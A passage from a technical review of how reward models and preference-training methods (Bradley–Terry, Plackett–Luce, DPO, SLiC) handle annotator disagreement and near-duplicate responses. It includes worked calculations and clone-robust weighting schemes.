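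The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to another, across 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A reward function was fitted to each simulated person, and the average of those functions was treated as the truth. The sign estimator disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard reward learning. It also reduced the angle between the estimated and true directions of the reward from 63° to 41°. The sign estimator did better, too, than a more complex method that sorted annotators into two, three or five groups.

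The simulated population didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method can tolerate some departures from it, but not all. In another example from the paper, 70% of people gain 1 from a response and 30% lose a much larger amount M. Standard training favours the response because people choose it in slightly more than half of comparisons, although its average reward is negative. The sign estimator would favour it too, since it follows the majority. For the same reason, the estimator would choose kind 1 in the standard example even if the 40% gained twice as much from kind 2.

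### Response times

If choices don't reveal how much people care, the time they take might. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. It treats a decision as a random walk that starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, v. The person chooses when the walk reaches b or −b. A large difference in reward usually leads to a fast choice. If we ignore the timing, the probability of choosing the first option is

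1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)),

which is the Bradley–Terry model again.

Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1 and weight it according to its response time. They derive the weights so that the average weighted choice equals the population's average difference in reward, and they estimate b from the fastest responses. With enough data, the method finds the correct average even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. In a comparison of y1 with y3, people who gained twice as much from kind 2 would tend to choose it faster, so the weighted choices would reflect the 0.8 to 0.6 advantage that the unweighted choices do not show.

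In simulations, the new method's error kept falling as the sample grew, while the error of Bradley–Terry estimation levelled off. The researchers also tested both methods on 13,793 decisions by 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and $10 later. They compared each estimate with the average of the participants' individually fitted preferences, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. With 5,000 choices, the new method reached about 0.998, against 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley–Terry. The improvement is small because Bradley–Terry was already close to the target on these data.

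The paper doesn't test the method on judgements of text, and standard preference datasets don't record response times. The method also assumes that everyone has the same b, meaning that they are equally cautious. Under that assumption, a careful annotator who is slow over every choice would look almost indifferent, and a hasty one would seem to have strong preferences. Long answers also take longer to read than short ones, whatever the annotator thinks of them. The paper discusses adjustments for time spent on things other than deciding, but a developer would need to separate reading time from deciding time before treating a fast choice as a strong preference.

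## Converting choices and rankings into pairs

When annotators compare one response of each kind, the kind that more people want gets the higher reward. A developer who has already collected picks from queries with more than two responses could therefore try to turn each pick into pairs and train on those. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility in their closing remarks, saying it could give more robust results but may have other flaws. They don't test it. The calculations below, which are not from their paper, test it for picks and rankings.

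### Splitting a single pick

The obvious conversion treats the chosen response as preferred to each of the others. In the standard example, choosing y1 gives two pairs, y1 over y2 and y1 over y3.

The 60% of annotators who want kind 1 each produce one pair in which kind 1 beats kind 2, so kind 1 wins an average of 0.6 cross-kind pairs per query. The 40% who want kind 2 each produce two such pairs, because y3 beats both y1 and y2, so kind 2 wins an average of 0.8. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these pairs scores y3 higher than y1 and y2 by ln(0.8/0.6) = ln(4/3), the same gap as fitting the logit model to the original picks.

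The conversion fails because a single pick leaves out some of the annotator's preferences. Someone who picks y1 would also choose y2 over y3, but no pair in the data records this. When someone picks y3, the data record both of their preferences between the two kinds of response, y3 over y1 and y3 over y2.

The same thing happens in queries of any composition. Suppose a query has n responses, k of them of kind 1, and annotators pick a response of kind 1 with probability c. A pick of kind 1 beats n − k responses of kind 2, and a pick of kind 2 beats k responses of kind 1. On average, kind 1's wins minus its losses are

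c(n − k) − (1 − c)k = n(c − k/n).

Here k/n is the fraction of the responses shown that are of kind 1. Over many queries of the same size, kind 1 therefore loses more cross-kind pairs than it wins exactly when its offered share is above its chosen share. The original loss goes wrong under the same condition. The calculation makes no assumption about why annotators pick the responses they do. Xu and colleagues prove a matching result for the original loss as a step towards their Proposition 4. This result holds for any set of picks, as long as the reward model gives each kind a single score.

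Converting the picks into pairs changes only the size of the error, and only slightly. When the starting model writes kind 1 responses 80% of the time and the population is the usual 60–40 split, four responses per query put kind 1 behind by 0.27 with the converted pairs and 0.30 with the original picks. With ten responses, the gaps are 0.84 and 0.91.

Some developers might keep only one randomly chosen loser per query, to avoid counting the same pick several times. In a query of n responses, this divides the cross-kind wins of both kinds by n − 1, so their ratio stays the same. In the standard example, the wins are halved to 0.3 and 0.4, and the fitted gap is still ln(4/3).

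The conversion would not have fixed the problem in the Oppenheimer experiment either. With three GPT-4 responses and one GPT-3.5 response per query, GPT-3.5 would have won more of the pairs that compare the two models, an average of 0.9 per query against 0.7 for GPT-4.

*Rushes* (2026) is a dataset in which people choose one option, usually from four, as a story unfolds. To make the data suitable for reward models and DPO, it converts each choice into pairs of the chosen option and each rejected one. Its own evaluation instead measures how often a model predicts which option a person chose from the full set, on the grounds that pairwise metrics would measure something different. The conversion does little harm if the options take the story in different directions, but more if several are effectively the same.

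Converting picks into pairs can also mislead an analysis that involves no training. In one check of whether people favour responses that agree with the user, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands 3,144 four-way picks into 9,432 pairs. The picked response was the more agreeable one in 16.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 15.7%. This looks like indifference, but a majority that likes agreeable responses could produce the same near-tie if those responses were common enough to split its picks. If responses are either agreeable or not, the formula above gives a difference of zero whenever agreeable responses make up the same share of picks as of responses offered.

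That risk is probably smaller than usual here because the responses were deliberately varied. The picks come from Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three responses that a model had written to differ from one another, plus one ordinary response.

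*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats the same dataset as pairwise judgments and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each of 2,387 people. Fitting people separately removes most of the problem, because the reversal comes from pooling the picks of people who disagree. Someone who always wants kind 1 never picks kind 2 when both are available, so near-duplicates can't make kind 2 look better in that person's model.

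### Splitting a full ranking

A full ranking contains the comparisons that a single pick leaves out. In the standard example, the 60% who want kind 1 rank y1 and y2 above y3, in either order, and the other 40% rank y3 first. Each ranking contains two cross-kind pairs, so kind 1 wins 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 pairs per query and kind 2 wins 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The Bradley–Terry fit gives kind 1 a lead of ln(1.2/0.8) = ln(3/2), the same lead it would have if people compared y1 with y3 directly.

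InstructGPT's developers used this conversion, and in the dichotomy model it gives the right gap for every mix of responses. Each annotator ranks every response of the kind they want above every response of the other kind, so kind 1 wins a fraction p of the cross-kind pairs however many near-duplicates the query contains.

Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the same rankings gives a different answer. Write x for exp(r(y1) − r(y3)), and give y1 and y2 the same score. For the 60% who want kind 1, the model multiplies the probability of picking a kind 1 response from all three by the probability of then picking the other one over y3. For the 40% who put y3 first, the remaining choice is between y1 and y2, and x has no effect on it. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the score gap is zero when

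1.2 = 2x/(2x + 1) + 0.6x/(x + 1).

The solution is x = 2, so kind 1 leads by ln 2, or about 0.69, instead of the correct 0.41. The fitted model predicts that 67% of people will prefer y1 to y3, when the true figure is 60%.

Two errors here have opposite effects, and the second is larger. First, when choosing a favourite, people who prefer kind 1 split their picks between y1 and y2, which lowers the score of both. Second, only people whose favourite was of kind 1 choose a runner-up between y2 and y3, and they all choose kind 1 again. The model treats this as new evidence that y2 is better than y3, although it comes from a group already known to prefer kind 1.

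If a share p of people want kind 1, the slope at equal scores is 1.5p − 2/3, so the Plackett–Luce fit gives kind 1 the higher reward whenever p is above 4/9. Near-duplicates now help their own kind. For example, kind 1 gets the higher reward even when 45% of people want it and 55% want kind 2.

The next table shows how much support kind 1 needs to get the higher reward, depending on what is in the query and how the developer uses the annotators' answers.

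| Responses of kind 1 and kind 2 | Single picks, fitted directly or split into pairs | Rankings split into all pairs | Rankings fitted with Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 and 1 | 75% | 50% | 41% |
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 50% | 32% |

Partial rankings fall between single choices and full rankings. If annotators see three responses of kind 1 and one of kind 2 but rank only their top two, kind 1 needs about 56% support under the Plackett–Luce model. With the same preferences, it needs 75% if annotators choose only their favorite and 41% if they rank all four responses.

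The two kinds of error also behave differently when developers keep drawing new queries from the latest policy. With single picks, a kind of response loses reward as it becomes more common, which limits its spread. Plackett–Luce fits to rankings have the opposite effect, so the starting policy can determine which group of people the final model serves. Suppose 45% of people want kind 1 and each query has four responses. If the policy starts by writing kind 1 80% of the time, kind 1 needs only about 44% support to get the higher reward, so it spreads further. If the policy starts with an even mix, kind 1 needs 50% support, so it dies out.

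A developer can also keep only the best and worst response from each ranking, as Tang and Feng describe. With rankings from people, this would give the correct gap in the standard example. Supporters of kind 1 always rank a kind 1 response first and y3 last, and supporters of kind 2 rank y3 first and a kind 1 response last, so the wins split 0.6 to 0.4. Annotators could pick the best and worst responses without ordering the ones in between.

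### Which combinations are in use

Whether training is safe depends on the combination of query format and loss. The Bradley–Terry loss gives the score gap the right sign when rankings are split into all pairs, but the wrong sign when single picks are split into pairs. Three-response queries can lead to any of the score gaps below.

| What the annotator provides | How the developer uses it | Score gap in the standard example, kind 1 minus kind 2 | Examples |
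|---|---|---|---|
| One pick | Logit model, all responses together | −0.29 | Yang and colleagues; the single-pick method of Tang and Feng |
| One pick | Bradley–Terry, pick against each other response | −0.29 | *Rushes* |
| Full ranking | Bradley–Terry, all pairs | +0.41 | InstructGPT; a comparison method in Katkuri and colleagues |
| Best and worst | Bradley–Terry, one pair | +0.41 | Common in academic work, usually with scores from a reward model |
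| Full ranking | Plackett–Luce | +0.69 | The main method of Katkuri and colleagues |

Researchers now fairly often fit Plackett–Luce models to rankings by AI models. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had each language model rank its own candidate responses before training it. They gave the model Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and had it repeatedly pick the response that best fitted the constitution from those remaining, until none were left. They then fitted a Plackett–Luce model in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of its scores on 89 criteria.

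In this set-up a single judge applies a single document, so there is much less disagreement than in a population of people, and near-duplicate responses can cause less distortion. Gaebler and colleagues also note that repeated samples from one model often differ very little, so to vary the responses they instructed the model to write ones with particular properties, such as different ratings of the same poem.

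Katkuri and colleagues compared the two uses of rankings by fitting a Plackett–Luce model and an all-pairs Bradley–Terry model to rankings of robot images. They tested three tasks with three ranking sizes each, and only one of the nine comparisons was nominally significant. In that comparison, a button-pressing task with five images per ranking, Plackett–Luce reached 26% success and all-pairs Bradley–Terry 7%. The difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.405). Each figure is an average of only five training runs, so moderate differences would have been hard to detect.

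Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) report a small advantage for whole rankings in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They trained each of three language models twice, once with ordinary DPO on pairs and once with a Plackett–Luce version of DPO, using the same number of optimisation steps. The Plackett–Luce version improved the rank correlation between the model's ordering of responses and the target ranking by 0.005 to 0.014.

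Neither comparison tests the case in which the calculations above predict a difference. The robot images all came from a task with one clear goal, and one AI model ranked them. Haldar and colleagues took their rankings from a single reward model and discarded those in which neighbouring responses had similar scores. Their data therefore contained no disagreement between annotators and few near-ties. On such data, the two losses should usually favour the same response.

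OpenAI has collected rankings from people who disagree. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a series of contested prompts. The project's main product is a set of written criteria, not a reward model. To check those criteria, the researchers ran a further study in which 982 participants ranked three responses per prompt, then split the rankings into pairs and left out ties. All three responses were versions of the same original answer, so near-duplicates were likely, and splitting the rankings into all pairs was a sensible way to handle them. The researchers also averaged each response's position across participants, which amounts to a Borda count and can be sensitive to clones.

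### Algorithms that fail on pairs

Asking annotators only for pairs removes the reversal from standard reward learning and from DPO. But Xu and colleagues show that two other algorithms can still fail on ordinary pairwise data because of near-duplicate responses that the annotators never see.

Inclusive learning aims for proportional representation, which in the standard example means writing kind 1 60% of the time. It uses the policy itself as the reward model, by taking the logarithm of a response's probability as its score. The loss is

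L(π) = −Σ ln [π(y) / Σ π(y′)] + β · KL(π, π0),

where the outer sum runs over the queries, y is the response that the annotator picked, and the inner sum runs over all the responses in the query.

Suppose kind 1 has 10 possible wordings and kind 2 has m, and that the policy writes all wordings of a kind equally often. Each query has one response of each kind, and 60% of annotators pick kind 1. With enough data the KL penalty hardly matters, and the loss is lowest when

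π(y1) / (π(y1) + π(y2)) = 0.6,

with y2 here standing for a response of kind 2. Each wording of kind 1 is then 1.5 times as likely as each wording of kind 2. But there are 10 wordings of kind 1 and m of kind 2, so the probability that the policy writes kind 1 is

10 × 1.5 / (10 × 1.5 + m) = 15 / (15 + m).

With m = 10, this is 0.6, as intended, but with m = 100 it is 0.13. The annotators' choices are the same in both cases, and only the number of ways to phrase the less popular answer has changed.

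Proposition 6 generalises this result to queries of any size. If the number of wordings of kind 1 stays fixed while the number of kind 2 grows without limit, the probability of writing kind 1 falls to zero for almost any sufficiently large dataset. A larger majority in favour of kind 1 only delays this decline. If 90% of people wanted kind 1, it would still make up just half of the output once kind 2 had 90 wordings.

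DPO avoids this problem on pairs because it compares how much the policy has changed each response's probability from the starting model. If a kind has many wordings, each starts with a low probability, and dividing by that probability cancels the effect of the number of wordings. If the starting model mixes the two kinds evenly and β is 1, a policy trained with DPO would produce kind 1 in 60% of its responses for every value of m, which is the target that inclusive learning misses.

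The other algorithm is sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC, which trains the policy to give the picked response a clearly higher probability than the rejected one. For a pair in which the annotator picked y over y′, the loss is

L(π) = Σ max(0, δ − ln [π(y) / π(y′)]) + β · KL(π, π0).

The number δ is a margin. A pair stops contributing to the loss once the picked response is at least exp(δ) times as likely as the other. SLiC fails in the same way as inclusive learning as the number of wordings of kind 2 grows (Proposition 7).

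The printed proof of Proposition 7 has the ratio of the two probabilities upside down, but the conclusion survives the correction. With plenty of data and a majority for kind 1, the corrected loss is lowest when each wording of kind 1 is exp(δ) times as likely as each wording of kind 2. The policy then writes kind 1 with probability

10 · exp(δ) / (10 · exp(δ) + m),

which also falls to zero as m grows. The size of the majority doesn't appear in this formula, so 55% support and 95% support lead to the same policy.

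| Wordings of kind 2 | Inclusive learning | SLiC with δ = 1 | DPO with β = 1, from an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | 13% | 21% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 60% |

Xu and colleagues infer that inclusive learning and SLiC will favour longer responses. In their example, one idea takes about ten words to express and another takes about a thousand. There are far more ways to phrase the long answer, so the policy would tend to give it even if 60% of people preferred the short one.

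The argument is plausible, but Tang and Feng's evidence for it is a simulation in which all wordings of the same kind are equally likely. A real language model gives some phrasings much higher probability than others, so the effective number of wordings is smaller than the number of possible ones. They also mention methods that use a different score, SimPO and AlphaPO, which adjust the log-probability of a response for its length. That adjustment might offset much of the bias towards long answers, but the two propositions don't cover it.

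### Choosing a query format

If annotators disagree and a developer can choose the format, the calculations support using either pairs or rankings split into all their pairs. The choice between these two depends mostly on cost.

Rankings reduce how much annotators have to read, but the ten pairs from a ranking of five responses are not ten separate opinions. In the dichotomy model, a ranking shows only one thing about the two kinds of response, which is the kind the annotator wants. A single comparison between one response of each kind shows the same thing, so a developer needs about the same number of people in both formats to measure a 60–40 split with a given precision.

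Larger queries are more likely to contain both kinds of response. If the model writes kind 1 80% of the time, 32% of pairs contain both kinds, compared with 48% of queries with three responses and 59% of queries with four. An annotator who reads a thousand responses therefore sees about 160 informative queries in pairs, 160 in threes and 147 in fours. If reading responses is most of the work, larger queries don't reduce the work of finding informative queries. They do help if the annotator has to read a long document in the prompt first, or if the responses differ in many ways and a ranking reveals several preferences at once.

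The cost of using an AI judge depends on the number of calls. Katkuri and colleagues found no consistent advantage for rankings over pairwise comparisons when both used the same number of calls. On a drawer-opening task, ranking four images at a time led to 86% success, compared with 89% for single pairs. On a door-closing task, ranking five images led to 54% success, compared with 39% for pairs. When they cut the number of rankings on the drawer task to a quarter, using three images each, success fell to 49%.

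Rankings also force annotators to make distinctions they may not care about. An annotator who likes y1 and y2 equally still has to put one of them first. If they decide at random, this adds noise to the comparison between y1 and y2 but doesn't affect how either compares with y3. If they decide by length or by position on the screen, the reward model will learn that habit, although shuffling the responses reduces position bias. Longer lists are likely to contain more of these near-ties.

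Haldar and colleagues discarded rankings with near-ties. This approach would remove many of the queries that contain near-duplicate responses, and any evidence they provide about contested questions. The follow-up study by Hitzig and colleagues allowed ties, which keeps those queries and does not force annotators to choose.

Allowing ties would also repair single picks. If annotators could mark every response they consider tied for best, supporters of kind 1 would mark y1 and y2, and both responses would count as beating y3. Kind 1 would win 1.2 cross-kind pairs per query and kind 2 would win 0.8, as with full rankings, but annotators would not have to rank the responses. This works only if annotators are indifferent between the tied responses and mark them all. Anyone who slightly prefers y1 and marks only that one brings back part of the error.

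The main argument against splitting rankings into pairs is that it discards information. Haldar and colleagues say that pairwise methods are inherently less efficient because they ignore how the comparisons within a ranking fit together. Tang and Feng warn that reducing richer feedback to pairs may distort the original preferences. Both are right that something is lost, because once the pairs are separated, the data no longer show that the people who like y1 are the same people who like y2.

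However, the Plackett–Luce model doesn't use that information correctly either. Its greater efficiency depends on people choosing as the model assumes. In the standard example they don't, so more data only reduces the uncertainty around an estimated gap that is too large. Even when the assumption holds, the advantage may not appear in practice. Katkuri and colleagues cite a study in which splitting rankings into pairs was faster and performed better than fitting the same rankings with Plackett–Luce.

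No format can help if the queries lack the responses that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models in the ordinary way. On average, only 15% of the sets contained at least one response expressing traditional values, although many people in their survey preferred such responses. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. More varied sets should also contain fewer near-duplicates, which makes single picks less risky.

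When a product collects only single choices, as the customer-service tool does, splitting them into pairs does not remove the reversal.

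## Giving near-duplicate responses less weight

A developer who can't change the query format could give near-duplicate responses less weight in training. Procaccia and colleagues developed such a method for pairwise comparisons, where near-duplicates cause a different problem from the split picks in the standard example.

### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

With only two kinds of response, near-duplicates do no harm in pairwise training. With three or more kinds, there may be no set of scores that matches every comparison, and the ranking can then depend on how many responses of each kind are in the data.

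In an example from the paper, 40% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c, 30% rank them c, a, b, and 30% rank them b, c, a. Each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model, so they usually but not always choose the response they rank higher. The table gives each response's chance of winning a comparison and its average win rate before and after the developer adds an exact copy of c.

| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average win rate | With a copy of c |
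|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by average win rate, as the Borda count does, so adding the copy of c moves the top score from a to b. Response b usually beats c and now does so twice, while a usually loses to c. When annotators pick only one response, a near-duplicate harms its original by taking some of its picks, whereas in pairwise data it also affects the other responses' win rates by giving each of them another opponent.

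### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if it meets the following condition. For any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one

- changes no existing response's score by more than δ, and
- gives the new response a score within δ of its neighbour's.

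The condition applies only when the data match the population's true preferences on every pair. With a small sample, comparisons with a near-duplicate provide information, so they should be allowed to change the scores.

For text, a developer could use the distance between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent what a text says. The developer can easily handle exact copies by merging them before training. Merging isn't enough for near-duplicates, because any merging rule needs a cutoff, and a response just outside it would still shift the scores.

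### Weighting the comparisons

Procaccia and colleagues give each response y a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to y than to any other response in the data. Responses equally close to a point share it equally. The weights add up to 1.

To illustrate this, the paper treats the possible responses as points in a square with sides of length 1. The data contain responses at three of the corners, and the developer then adds a near-duplicate of the one at (1, 1).

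| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two near-duplicates have a combined weight of 0.42, not far above the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone. The other weights change only a little.

The weights then multiply the terms of the usual pairwise loss:

L(r) = −Σ w(x) w(y) P(x preferred to y) ln [exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))] + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)².

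The first sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses, and λ sets the size of a penalty on large scores. Minimising this loss ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, Σ w(y) P(x preferred to y). Suppose a, b and c each start with a weight of one third, and the copy of c takes half of c's weight. Response a then has a weighted win rate of 53% and b has 50%, the same as before the developer added the copy.

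Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones. They assume that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards, and that each annotator's rewards for any two responses differ by at most a constant K times the distance between the responses.

One step of the printed proof is wrong because it uses the smallest weight before the near-duplicate is added. It needs the smallest weight afterwards, which can shrink towards zero as the two responses get closer. The theorem still holds, because a response's own weight cancels out of the equation that determines its score. If every weighted win rate changes by at most δ, every score changes by at most δ/λ.

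The theorem doesn't guarantee a good ranking. In the example with a, b and c, the ranking no longer depends on how many copies of c there are, but it still depends on how much of the space lies closest to c. If that share is above about 42%, b gets the top score even without a copy. Halpern and colleagues, who include all three of the original paper's authors, say that the guarantee depends on the chosen embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses.

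Procaccia and colleagues justify measuring weights by volume on the grounds that the weighted loss approximates the loss a developer would get if annotators compared every possible response. Each actual response stands in for the points nearest to it. The justification is reasonable if the space consists of plausible answers, but many points in an embedding space correspond to no text that anyone would write, and those points also count towards the weights.

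### The "Describe Paris" study

To test the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini both to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate the annotators. The descriptions focused on romance, art or food, and there were three annotator types:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
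| 30% | art | food | romance |

These preferences follow the same pattern as the rankings of a, b and c. For each of 1,000 comparisons, the researchers drew two topics at random, had the model write a description for each, and asked a simulated annotator to choose between them. They built a second dataset in the same way but added "restaurants" as a fourth topic. This raised the share of descriptions about food from about a third to about half.

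The reward models were neural networks that scored a description from its embedding. With standard training, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art did once the restaurant descriptions were included. With weighted training, the average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same. The researchers treated the space of possible responses as a cube in the embedding space, and other choices gave similar results.

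The example with a, b and c predicts the switch from romance to art, with food in the role of c. The study shows that the failure can occur with real text and a neural network, although the researchers chose the preferences that produce it. They say that a plain request to describe Paris would probably get more balanced answers, and that the study doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice.

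### Applying the weights to single picks

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) noted that people can easily copy an AI model's responses with small changes. It also argued that a rule satisfying independence of clones would prevent a failure that earlier work had blamed on Luce's IIA. Such a rule needs some way to tell which responses are clones. A developer can identify them from full rankings, because every annotator places clones next to each other, but must judge similarity from the text if annotators only pick one response.

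The calculations in the rest of this section test whether similarity weights can correct the error in the standard example, where y1 and y2 each get 30% of the picks and y3 gets 40%. These calculations are not from the papers.

Weighting the terms of the pairwise loss doesn't help. If we split the picks into pairs, y1 and y2 each beat y3 in 30% of queries and lose to it in 40%. Suppose y1 and y2 have weights of 1/4 each and y3 has a weight of 1/2. The comparisons of y3 with y1 and with y2 are then both multiplied by 1/8, which leaves the ratio of wins to losses unchanged. Without a penalty on large scores, y3 still leads by ln(4/3). Any other positive weights give the same lead, because they only change how much each comparison counts, and both comparisons favour y3 by the same ratio.

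Multiplying each pick by the picked response's weight makes the error worse. If y1 and y2 have half the weight of y3, the picks count as 0.15, 0.15 and 0.4, and y3's lead grows from 0.29 to 0.98. The opposite adjustment is to count each pick of y1 or y2 twice, because each has one near-duplicate in the query. The totals are then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and kind 1 leads by ln(3/2), as it should. In effect, this assumes that anyone who picks y1 likes y2 just as much.

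### Weights inside the choice formula

The developer can also put the weights into the formula for the probability of a pick:

P(y picked from Y) = w(y) exp(r(y)) / Σ w(y′) exp(r(y′)).

In the standard example, let y1 and y2 have weights of 1/2 and y3 a weight of 1. To match the observed picks, the scores must satisfy

(1/2) exp(r(y1)) / exp(r(y3)) = 0.3/0.4.

So exp(r(y1) − r(y3)) = 3/2, and kind 1 leads by ln(3/2), the same gap that comparing y1 with y3 directly would give.

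Giving near-duplicates less weight works for any mix of responses in the dichotomy model. If a query has k responses of one kind, each gets a weight of 1/k, so together they count as one response. The predicted share for kind 1 then depends only on the score gap, not on the offered share. In the Oppenheimer experiment, giving each of the three GPT-4 responses a weight of 1/3 would have produced a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of GPT-4 instead of 0.25 against it.

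The change to the training code is small because multiplying by w(y) is the same as adding ln w(y) to the score while fitting the reward model. The developer leaves this term out when training the policy, since it describes the query and not the quality of the response. For DPO, the developer adds the term to β ln(π(y)/π0(y)).

Transport economists use a similar correction, called path-size logit, to model how travellers choose between routes that share roads. A route that shares no roads with the others has a size of 1, and two identical routes have a size of 1/2 each. The model adds the logarithm of a route's size to its score, usually after multiplying the logarithm by a coefficient that researchers estimate from the data.

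That coefficient would be useful for RLHF too. Full weights are correct only if near-duplicates split their picks completely, so they would overcorrect for the smaller shifts that Bakshi and colleagues measured. The right coefficient is the measured shift in log-odds divided by ln 2, which is about 0.14 for the AI judges and about 0.58 for the people whose options included both Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1.

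Overcorrecting for duplicates can give some responses higher rewards than others that are equally popular. Suppose three responses each appeal to a separate group of annotators, and the groups are the same size. If the developer mistakenly treats two of the responses as duplicates, each of those two would get a reward ln 2 higher than the third's.

A model can fit the data well even if the weights are wrong. If every query has the same mix of responses, the model can match the annotators' picks exactly with any positive weights, because the scores adjust to compensate. To estimate the coefficient, a developer needs some queries that show responses with their near-duplicates and others that show similar responses without them. Even a modest number of these query pairs would help.

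#### Why each query needs its own weights

Annotators' picks split only among the responses shown, so the developer must calculate the weights separately for each query. If a query shows only y1 and y3, both should have a weight of 1. Carrying over y1's weight of 1/2 from the larger query would give kind 1 a lead of ln 3, or about 1.10, instead of the correct 0.41.

But weights calculated within each query can't fix the problem in the Paris study. There, most comparisons were between descriptions of different topics, and each description would have a weight of 1. Training would then be the same as standard Bradley–Terry training. If a developer's queries contain many near-duplicates and the dataset also overrepresents some kinds of response, the developer would need to correct for both.

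### Choosing the weights

The weights in the unit-square example work in the pairwise loss but would be dangerous inside the choice formula. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, point out that two responses very close together can get entirely different weights. In the square, the near-duplicates have weights of 0.025 and 0.395. If the response at (0.9, 1) moves towards the one at (1, 1), the weight of the response at (1, 1) shrinks towards zero, then jumps to about 0.19 when the two coincide.

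Giving two near-duplicates unequal weights does little harm in the pairwise loss, because the other responses' scores depend mainly on the pair's combined weight. In the choice formula, however, each response's own weight matters. If annotators pick the two equally often, the one with the smaller weight would need a score 2.76 higher to match those picks. With β at 0.1, the policy would then favour it over the other by a factor of about a trillion, even though annotators have no preference between them.

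Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose weights that change gradually. They draw a ball of the same radius around each response and divide the weight of each point inside a ball equally among all the responses whose balls contain it. Two nearly identical responses have almost the same ball, so they get almost the same weight. The researchers prove that the method works in Euclidean space, but it doesn't work for every way of measuring distance.

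*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) removed that restriction. In the simplest version of its method, the developer connects any two responses whose distance is below a threshold, then groups connected responses that have the same neighbours. Each group gets an equal share of the weight, divided equally among its responses. The developer then averages each response's weight over thresholds from zero to some maximum.

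For example, suppose y1 and y2 are 0.1 apart, y3 is 1 away from both, and the thresholds run evenly from 0 to 0.5. For a fifth of the thresholds, all three responses are separate and get 1/3 each. For the rest, y1 and y2 share half of the weight. Averaged over all thresholds, the weights are 0.27 each for y1 and y2 and 0.47 for y3. With these weights, the choice formula puts kind 1 ahead by 0.27, which has the right sign but is smaller than the correct 0.41. This lead gets closer to 0.41 as y1 and y2 move closer together.

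### Where similarity of text misleads

Every version of the correction relies on a measure of distance between texts, but that distance can be a poor guide to how annotators value them.

Suppose y1 recommends a plan, y2 recommends it in very different words, and y3 is the same text as y1 with "not" inserted. An embedding might place y1 close to y3 and far from y2. If y1 and y3 therefore get weights of 1/2 and y2 gets 1, the fitted scores put y3 ahead of y1 by 0.29 and ahead of y2 by 0.98. Without weights, y3 would lead both by 0.29. The correction puts y2 further behind y3 and scores it below y1, although annotators value y1 and y2 equally.

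The theorem of Procaccia and colleagues offers little protection if one word can turn a good answer into a bad one. It assumes that rewards change gradually with distance, so K must be very large to allow for such a sharp change. The theorem then limits the change in scores only when two responses are extremely close.

Distance can also miss substitutes. Two detailed answers might present the same facts in a different order, or one might use a list and the other prose. If annotators don't care which they get, the two answers split the annotators' picks just as close paraphrases would. But if the embedding places them far apart, both keep a weight of 1 and the original error of ln(4/3) remains.

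A developer could instead define near-duplicates by people's preferences. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) does this for elections. One of its measures is the share of voters who would have to be removed before all the others ranked two candidates next to each other. In the standard example, this share is zero for y1 and y2 because no annotator puts y3 between them. Some separation is normal, since with three candidates the average pair is separated in a third of all rankings. Even a share of zero doesn't prove that people are indifferent, because voters can rank two candidates next to each other and still strongly prefer one.

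Measuring this requires several people to rank the same responses, but a developer with full rankings can already avoid the reversal by splitting them into pairs. Rankings would be more useful for checking a text-based measure on a small sample before applying it to a large set of single picks.

Delemazure's results also show that guarantees for exact clones may not extend to approximate ones. With four or more candidates, three voting rules that are independent of exact clones can all fail when even a tiny share of voters ranks another candidate between two near-clones. But in data from Scottish local elections, figure skating and small deliberating groups, removing one of two candidates was less likely to change the winner the closer the two were to being exact clones.

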